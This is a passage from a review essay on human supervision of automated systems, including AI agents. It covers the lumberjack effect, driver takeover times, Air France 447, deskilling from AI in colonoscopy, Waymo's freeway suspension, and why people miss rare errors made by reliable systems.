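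Their tally leaves out a result that supports the trade-off. In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots in a full-scope simulator with two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended a response. According to Manzey and colleagues, both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots made worse decisions than with no aid, especially with the aid that recommended actions. The meta-analysis's measure of performance after a failure covers only complete breakdowns of the automation, so it excludes bad advice.

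*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a simulator that reproduces a whole nuclear control room. It compared manual work with three degrees of automation in a computerised system that helped licensed operating crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. During the tests, a relief valve failed to close. More automation did not lower the crews' workload or impair their handling of the fault, and their situation awareness rose, contrary to the prediction.

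Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Their main objection is that the valve failed while the system helping the crews still worked. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose their automated help or receive bad help. If the help still works, a crew may well handle a broken valve better with more automation. Similarly, a supervisor might find it easier to repair a corrupted customer table with a capable agent than without one.

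This objection is sound about the original prediction, but the study is still relevant to safety. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* criticises a narrow definition of failure that would also exclude the faulty sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. However, MCAS acted on that sensor's false reading, whereas the support system in the nuclear study did not itself fail, so the crews never had to recover from anything it had done.

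Wickens and colleagues also questioned how the study measured situation awareness. On the questionnaire, operators had to say which of the plant's measurements were important, not what those measurements were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The reported rise may therefore reflect a better grasp of the procedure and be weak evidence of how closely the crews were following the plant.

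The study also had only eight crews in each condition. As a rough guide, when eight crews each work under two conditions, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average change is larger than the typical variation in that change from crew to crew. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between normal use and failure.

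The remaining objection is that operators, in their own ratings, reported more problems with being out of the loop as automation increased, which the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight. Professionals may well recognise a risk that doesn't arise in a short experiment, but their opinions can't replace a measurement of how crews cope when their support system fails.

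In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion and again cautioned designers about the lack of evidence from complex work. They are right that there is little of it. However, the nuclear study tested a different kind of failure with few crews, so it doesn't show that professionals are immune. The pilots' results are the clearest sign that, for professionals, a wrong recommendation can do more damage than wrong information. No study in this dispute shows how large the extra damage is in real work, or that it grows steadily with the degree of automation.

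Wickens and colleagues also point out that accident reports often list heavy automation and lost awareness as possible causes. These reports show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but they aren't enough to determine whether more automation makes it worse, because they seldom include the failures that crews handled well.

### Loss of situation awareness

Wickens attributes the lumberjack effect mainly to loss of situation awareness. With more automation, people look less often at the process it controls, so they are slower to notice a problem. Once they notice it, they may not understand it, because they have not been choosing the actions and the system has not shown them what it was doing or why. Loss of manual skill can add to the difficulty.

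Automation doesn't have to reduce awareness, because it also frees attention. A supervisor who no longer types in addresses could use that time to read the agent's log. She will know less about the update only if she spends the time on other work, though freeing people for other work is usually why a company automates. This may be one reason situation awareness rose with automation in two of the 11 experiments and fell in five.

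The meta-analysis is weak evidence that lost awareness causes the poor performance. It counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness, so its measure partly overlapped with the failures it was supposed to explain. Wickens himself calls the link between automation and awareness weak, and adds that a correlation between awareness and performance doesn't show that one causes the other.

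In one experiment, participants had to steer a simulated robot arm to a target using three camera views. They steered by hand, with an orange line that marked the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After practice, they completed six trials with correct coordinates. In the seventh, the coordinates were wrong and led the arm towards a table, and the proximity warning also failed.

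Participants were fastest and most accurate with the autopilot when the coordinates were correct, but did worst with it when they were wrong, measured by how often the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone. The line alone improved routine performance and did little harm when it was wrong. This result fits the proposed boundary better than the life-support experiment does, since people who steered along the line still had to make every movement themselves. But the autopilot both chose and carried out the movements, so the experiment can't separate the effects of losing those two tasks.

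If lost awareness is the cause, people should cope better with a failure when a display restores that awareness, even if the automation does just as much. Wickens describes a test of this idea from Fitri Trapsilawati's doctoral research in Singapore. The 48 participants had experience of air traffic control, and an aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. Its advice was perfect for several blocks, and then it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft too close to a third one. Controllers normally see the traffic from above, but half the participants also had a side view that showed the aircraft's altitudes and the recommended path.

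Without the side view, participants resolved far fewer conflicts when the aid first failed than when it was right. With the side view, the drop was much smaller, and routine performance improved slightly. Participants also answered questions during the task, such as how high one aircraft was relative to another. Those with the side view answered more correctly, whether or not the aid was reliable.

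The display clearly helped, but it may not have restored something that automation had taken away. Controllers without it had no vertical picture, so the display would probably also help someone working without an aid. The researchers also didn't test the display with a less automated aid. Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment, with both degrees of automation and both displays, has not been done.

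The side view showed controllers the data they needed to check the advice, rather than the aid's reasons for giving it. Designers often call both "transparency". Reviews of other experiments have found that displays of a system's goals and reasoning can also improve awareness and recovery from failures. For the company's supervisor, the equivalent would be to see both customer records and the email that prompted the change next to each merge the agent proposes. A statement from the agent that the records match would not help her check whether they do.

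### Applying the trade-off to AI aids

Researchers have barely begun to test this trade-off with generative AI. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that the technology automates all four stages of work at once, from gathering information to specifying an action, for nearly a billion people. The commentary notes that the earlier findings came from trained operators in limited fields, and leaves open whether the lumberjack effect will persist, intensify or change.

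The difference in training is smaller than this suggests, since most of the "trained operators" in the meta-analysis were students who had learned a laboratory task. A more important difference may be what users can check. In the life-support experiment, the instruments always showed evidence when the aid was wrong, and an alarm sounded for every fault. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract gets no alarm and can find an error only by reading the contract.

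AI systems also vary in how much they automate. A chatbot that drafts a letter leaves the user to decide whether to send it, while an agent with access to the user's email can send it without being asked. Testing the lumberjack effect requires varying the degree of automation while keeping the model the same, and researchers could do this with AI systems.

The company could run a small version of the missing test on copies of its customer database. One group of supervisors would have the agent flag duplicates, a second would have it recommend merges, and a third would let it make the merges. After several correct runs, the company would plant the same wrong match for all three groups, and later switch the agent off and ask them to finish by hand. To measure the agent's effect, the company would need to time everyone's manual work beforehand, as Manzey and colleagues did in their first block.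 It should also analyse the planted error separately from the shutdown, because a supervisor may recover well from one and badly from the other.

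## Taking over from a failed system, and losing the skill to do so

A supervisor who has to finish an agent's work by hand usually gets the harder part. An agent merging duplicate customer records, for example, will probably have merged the obvious ones before it fails, leaving her to resolve the ambiguous ones and repair any damage it has done. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same pattern in industrial plants, where designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, including anything abnormal. Automating the routine work also removes the practice that would have prepared operators for the harder tasks.

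An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years only watching the plant may control it like a beginner. Operators usually take over because something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. If they are out of practice, they may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

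Operators also need to know how the process generally behaves and what state it is in now. They learn how it behaves by running it and seeing the results. To learn its current state, operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of the day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

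Bainbridge argues from examples and a few earlier studies, so her paper can't show how fast skills fade or how often their loss causes accidents. Manzey and colleagues' students diagnosed faults no less accurately after losing their aid, but they had used it for only two hours. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice in their normal work.

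### From noticing a failure to regaining control

A takeover has several steps, and each can take longer than expected. The table shows what each step would involve if the customer agent began to merge the wrong records.

| Step | What the supervisor has to do | What makes it slower |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that something is wrong | No alarm sounds, or the automation compensates for a fault and hides it |
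| Understand | Work out which merges are wrong and why | She has not been following the work |
| Decide | Choose between stopping the agent, undoing merges and restoring a backup | The fault is unfamiliar, or several things go wrong at once |
| Act | Carry out the choice | She is busy with something else or lacks the necessary access |
| Stabilise | Get the database back to a correct state and keep it there | She is out of practice, or the damage has spread |

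How much a person can do after a system fails depends on how fast the failure develops. Bainbridge recommends that a process shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the crew or the automation has to stabilise it. For failures that develop within seconds, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

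### How quickly drivers take over

Most measurements of takeovers come from research on automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from an alert, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times they reported for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 83 metres in 2.72 seconds.

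To separate the influences on takeover time, the team fitted a statistical model to all the studies. Its baseline is an urgent situation in which the driver is looking at something other than the road, has both hands free, hears an alert and doesn't have to allow for other traffic. Each other row in the table changes one of these conditions.

| Condition | Predicted average takeover time |
|---|---|
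| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| No visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| Other traffic to allow for | 2.58 seconds |
| No audible alert | 2.66 seconds |
| A device in the driver's hand | 2.71 seconds |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 seconds |
| Low urgency | 3.43 seconds |

In studies that compared drivers with and without a handheld device, those with one took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Putting down a phone and moving the hands to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Practice also helps, since drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over.

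The effect of other traffic is less certain. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers. Traffic may slow drivers by giving them more to check, but it may also speed them up by making the situation more urgent.

In the model, urgency has the largest effect. Drivers with plenty of time check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take over, so a long takeover time may only mean that they saw no need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't think designers should necessarily aim for a low average. They would rather give drivers more time, for example with sensors that detect hazards from further away.

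The average also understates the danger because it leaves out drivers who didn't react at all. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many participants had already practised. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone. Crashes depend mainly on the slowest drivers, such as those who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't show how much time would be safe.

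A fast response can still be a poor one. Takeover time ends when the driver first touches the controls, so it doesn't measure whether the action helped. In several of the studies, drivers under heavy mental load or time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. An earlier review of eleven studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that drivers with more time took over more slowly but better. Similarly, the customer agent's supervisor could press the stop button within a second, but if the agent had deleted one record and not yet updated the other, stopping the questionable merge at that point would lose a customer's information.

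### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet with two copilots in the cockpit. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

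The autopilot and the automatic engine control disconnected because the speed measurements no longer agreed. The flight computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a different set of rules for turning the pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, alternate law gives less protection against leaving the safe range of flight. The pilots therefore had to fly by hand without reliable speed readings and with fewer safeguards against their own mistakes.

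| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot at the controls takes over and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

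The copilot at the controls took over at once, and the other soon identified the loss of speed readings and the change to alternate law. But the copilot at the controls first made things worse by moving the stick from side to side, almost as far as it would go, and raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost about 50 knots. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The copilot at the controls lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

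An aircraft stalls when air meets its wings at too steep an angle for them to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. When the continuous stall warning began, the copilot at the controls applied full power but kept raising the nose. By the time the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute and meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees.

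At about the same moment, the speed measurements became invalid again and the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid and the warning resumed. A crew that had not worked out what was happening could easily have misread the warning.

The BEA concluded that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault, did not recognise the approaching stall and never diagnosed the stall. They had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began and more than three and a half minutes after that. They responded as quickly as the average driver in the takeover studies, who took under three seconds, but they did not understand the situation, and their first action made it much harder to handle.

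The crash of Air France Flight 447 is better evidence of pilots never acquiring skills than of pilots losing them. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, although one had 4,479 hours on the type. Long experience with an automated aircraft therefore doesn't guarantee that a pilot has practised what a takeover requires. The captain had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but he was out of the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected.

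### Does using AI erode skill?

To show that automation erodes a skill, researchers have to measure people's unaided work before and after they start using the automation. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this at four centres in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. They then turned the software on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

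The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

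The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the drop, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The busier doctors may also have examined each patient more quickly. The study did not record how long doctors spent looking for growths, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest drops, which could partly reflect a return to their usual level after an unusually good period.

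The results with the software switched on add to these doubts. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already made doctors worse at the unaided work it was compared with. But the detection rate would also have fallen, with and without AI, if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

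Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. It would be surprising if people with decades of practice forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI. In that case, a reminder or feedback on their results might be enough, whereas a doctor who had lost the skill would need retraining.

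A longer study in Japan found no decline in unaided detection. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived appeared to improve.

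The Japanese study was also observational, and its results are open to dispute. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested the software might distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, but thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation. If so, changes in the mix of patients over the three years could also have hidden a loss of skill.

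In both studies, doctors kept working without AI some of the time, which may have protected their skills. Neither study shows what happens when someone stops doing unaided work altogether, as the customer agent's supervisor might. Other evidence from medicine is scarce. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study.

Randomised experiments show cause and effect more clearly, but over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports three such experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension, with 1,222 participants. AI help improved people's results at first, but when the researchers took it away, these people did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Their giving up more often suggests that they lost motivation as well as ability, much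 as Budzyń and colleagues suspected of the doctors.

These experiments measured performance immediately after brief use of AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill. It also cites a randomised trial in which programmers learned less about an unfamiliar software library when they had access to AI, and a study that found no later decline after AI help. The programming trial tested how well people learn a new skill, so it is more relevant to a newly hired supervisor than to one who used to merge records by hand.

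How people use AI help may affect their skill more than whether they have it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles that varied the cost of asking an AI for help. People asked more often when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was removed, and people who had put more effort into solving puzzles themselves gained more skill. Participants chose when to ask, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who asks.

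Wu and colleagues also found that people did worse without AI than their results with it suggested. A company could likewise overestimate its supervisor's skill if it judges her by the records she and the agent produce together. Occasionally giving her a batch to merge alone would give the company a better measure of her skill and keep her in practice. Bainbridge suggests keeping operators in practice by having them control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. For rare faults, Bainbridge recommends simulators, but these can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators need to practise general strategies as well as fixed responses.

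### When nobody is on board to take over

Some automated systems have no operator on the spot, so they have to deal with unusual situations themselves or stop safely. Waymo says its driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. In a comparison covering five metropolitan areas, it found that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

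Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar overall conclusion from a smaller data set of about 50 million driverless miles, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on average is therefore strong, at least on the roads where they do most of their driving.

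On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In another incident, a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

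A car with a low average crash rate can still perform badly in rare situations. Suppose one mile in 1,000 runs through a construction zone, and a car crashes 100 times as often there as elsewhere. Its overall crash rate would be about 10 per cent higher than if it handled construction zones as well as other roads. An advantage of 82 per cent over human drivers would shrink to about 80 per cent, and few people looking at the total would notice. A count of injury crashes also leaves out cases where a car enters a closed lane without hurting anyone, although the same behaviour could kill a road worker another time.

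According to an earlier version of its safety page, Waymo compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets. If it still does, the 82 per cent figure doesn't show how its cars compare with people on freeways. A human driver can also work out what a police officer slowing traffic wants without having seen that exact situation before.

Removing the driver avoids relying on a person who may be inattentive or out of practice. But the car must then detect when it can't handle a situation, which is difficult if it misreads a construction zone as an open lane. On a quiet street it can often stop at the side of the road, but a stopped car on a freeway is itself a hazard, so shutting down there is not simple in Bainbridge's terms.

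In November, people at a regulator and a company intervened after the incidents, when they could keep other cars out of construction zones but not steer a car already in one. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo will continue freeway testing with trained specialists. These specialists will have to watch a car that rarely requires intervention and be ready to take over when it does.

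## Why people miss the rare errors of reliable systems

As an automated system becomes more reliable, its users tend to notice a smaller share of its remaining errors. Suppose the customer agent updates 1,000 records and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. Its supervisor often sees errors, so she stays alert and catches 60 per cent of them. After an upgrade, the agent gets only 0.5 per cent of the records wrong, and she catches 30 per cent of the errors. These detection rates are invented to illustrate a realistic pattern.

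| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 records | 50 | 5 |
| Share the supervisor catches | 60% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 3.5 |

The supervisor is now half as good at catching errors, but far fewer errors reach the customer records than before. Even if she stopped checking altogether, only five per 1,000 records would get through. If she had stayed as vigilant as before, two would get through, so her loss of vigilance adds 1.5 errors per 1,000 records.

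This comparison assumes that the average error does as much harm as before and that the company doesn't give the agent more work. If the upgrade removed mostly trivial errors and the remaining ones did six times as much harm on average, the undetected errors would do slightly more harm than before. The same would happen if the company gave the upgraded agent six times as many records. Lower vigilance is still a poor reason to keep a worse agent, but it matters a lot where one undetected error can do serious damage.

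To catch an error, a person has to look at the output and recognise that it is wrong. If a supervisor looks at 75 per cent of the wrong records and recognises the error in 80 per cent of those, they catch 60 per cent of the errors. When a system is reliable, people may look at a smaller share of its wrong outputs and recognise the error in a smaller share of those they look at.

### Watching one task while doing another

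*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation can make people worse at monitoring. Forty people used a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. Participants had to spot the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

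People missed failures when they had to fly an aircraft while monitoring an automated routine. After about 20 minutes, those whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant, so the displays were easy enough to read.

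The constant condition included routines with low reliability, so this comparison gives more reason to attribute people's reduced watchfulness to constant reliability than to high reliability. Regular drops in reliability may have reminded people that a routine could fail.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) describes two later studies that tested the effect of reliability more directly. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while they watched several displays for failures. The more reliable the system was, the more participants trusted it and the worse they monitored it. Reliability close to that of real equipment severely impaired monitoring.

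The complexity of the displays also had a large effect, and people missed more errors when monitoring required more thought. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation on the same studies, ranks complexity among the most important influences. Participants also got worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience, probably because they had mostly learned to expect nothing to happen.

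One of the tests had a single automation failure over three sessions. This is more realistic than a laboratory session with frequent failures, but one failure reveals little about any one person, because someone who missed it might have caught the next. Researchers can only compare how many people in each group noticed it. Bailey also found that people who reported more trust in automation monitored it worse. Trust may not have been the cause, since higher reliability both raised trust and impaired monitoring.

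### Where drivers look

Drivers of partially automated cars are in a similar position. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared this kind of driving with manual driving. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

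| Measure | Change with partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road and other relevant areas | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, such as using a phone, in all studies | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side tasks in simulators | +0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side tasks on real roads | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |

The change in where drivers looked is the best supported of these results. It did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads, and a test found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly positive findings. Drivers looked less at the road and more at both the instrument panel and other things away from the road. The extra glances at the instrument panel could have been part of supervising the automation, since the panel may show what the automation is doing.

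The evidence for an increase in side tasks is weaker. The overall increase comes mainly from three groups of drivers in simulators, and the same test suggested that studies finding no effect were missing. In studies on real roads, researchers usually monitored the drivers or restricted their phone use, which may have hidden an increase that occurs in ordinary driving.

Workload hardly changed when the car steered itself. Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising the car is boring and that drivers look around to keep themselves occupied. This would also explain why drivers differ from the people in the 1993 experiment, who monitored very well when they had nothing else to do. Drivers have no second task either, but they are free to find one. The meta-analysis did not measure boredom, so this explanation remains a guess.

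Habit may make the problem worse. In two of the studies, only drivers who were used to the automation did more side tasks with it than without. In another, drivers' glances away from the road grew longer over a 40-minute drive with automation, but not when they drove by hand. US guidelines for in-car displays class a single glance of more than two seconds as distracting, and a car at 110 kilometres an hour covers 61 metres in two seconds. The meta-analysis measured where drivers looked, so it can't show how many more hazards they missed.

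### Complacency and automation bias as effects of attention

Complacency means checking a system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is the habit of letting an aid replace one's own examination. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed them together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argued that the two overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Automation bias depends on similar processes, because someone who has an aid's answer gives less attention to the evidence behind it.

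For example, the customer agent's supervisor might stop opening the emails on which the agent bases its proposed changes. This lapse of attention would lead her to approve a wrong merge if the agent proposed one (an error of commission) and to miss a customer's new address if the agent overlooked it (an error of omission).

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A company is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by telling its supervisor to be careful or by having a colleague check the same recommendations.

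*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
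|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good clinical system's would be, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to rare errors. It does show that professionals sometimes follow bad advice on a task they can do without help.

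### When it makes sense to look less

People may be right to check a system less often when it rarely fails. They have other work to do, and most of the time they spend watching a reliable system is wasted. If they then miss a failure, it may be the result of a sensible decision.

If each fault appears on a display for 30 seconds and the operator glances at the display once a minute, she will miss half of all faults. If each fault costs a few dollars to repair, looking once a minute may already be too often. If a fault could damage a reactor, she should look much more often. Her detection rate is 50 per cent in both cases, so it can't show whether she is complacent.

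To find out whether people check a reliable system too rarely, researchers need to record how often people look as well as what they miss. They then need to compare how often people look with how often they should, given the failure rate, the harm from a missed failure and the other work that suffers when people stop to check.

Another approach is to change the conditions and see whether people adjust. A rational operator would check the automation more often if failures became more frequent or more serious, or if she had less other work. Participants in the 1993 experiment were much better at noticing failures when they had nothing else to do. They may have been dividing their time sensibly, but the result would also fit people who neglect the automated task whenever something more demanding comes up.

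Research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, hints that frequency matters more than stakes. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, some targets were more common than others and some earned a larger reward. When the common targets weren't the well-rewarded ones, frequency had the stronger effect on how well people searched. Even so, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. Giving priority to common targets can be reasonable, because a target that appears ten times as often is worth more in total than one with five times the reward.

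A supervisor can also respond sensibly to what she has seen and still check too little. If an agent gets one output in 1,000 wrong, a supervisor who examines 500 outputs has a 61 per cent chance of finding no errors. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, the chance is 95 per cent. So after 500 correct outputs she has little basis for telling which agent she has, although one needs ten times as much checking as the other.

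### Missing rare targets while looking for them

People miss rare things even when no machine is involved and searching is their only task. In a typical experiment, a person looks at a series of pictures and reports whether each contains a target, such as a letter T among Ls. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

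Older vigilance experiments had also found that people miss rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. Cancer is also rare in breast cancer screening, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray image stays in view until the radiologist decides to move on, so looking away at the wrong moment doesn't explain why radiologists miss cancers.

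*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. Rarity is probably not the only reason, since a small tumour or a well-hidden weapon is hard to see however often it occurs. But according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), experiments have found that both groups miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), and drivers are also more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare.

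Becker and colleagues describe three possible causes. People may give up the search sooner, demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or be less drawn to objects that resemble one. Demanding stronger evidence can be reasonable. Suppose an odd combination of details is ten times as likely to appear in a customer record the agent got wrong as in one it got right. If 5 per cent of records are wrong, about one in three of the odd ones contains an error, but if 0.5 per cent are wrong, only about one in 20 does. A supervisor who has investigated a dozen odd records and found no errors may well let the next one pass.

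Boredom may matter more than any of these causes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T. The T appeared in a tenth of the displays for some participants and in half for the others. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for more than half of the low-prevalence effect.

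The researchers did not control when people's minds wandered, so the study can't prove that mind wandering caused the misses. Mind wandering also can't be the whole explanation, because it made people slower to report that a display had no target. People who rarely saw targets were faster to report this than those who saw them often, probably because some of them also gave up the search early.

The effect of rarity is hard to remove. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts, such as making people wait before they answered or showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Filming people while they searched improved detection overall but did not reduce the effect.

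Adding extra targets helped people find rare ones. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a T in 250 pictures, 10 per cent of which contained one. In another round, the researchers added 50 pictures and told the students after each of these whether it had contained a T. In that round, the students found a larger share of the targets in the ordinary pictures and made hardly any false reports. The improvement was about the same whether the extra pictures came in one block, with a T in half of them, or were spread throughout, with a T in all of them. In the second version, 25 per cent of all the pictures contained a T.

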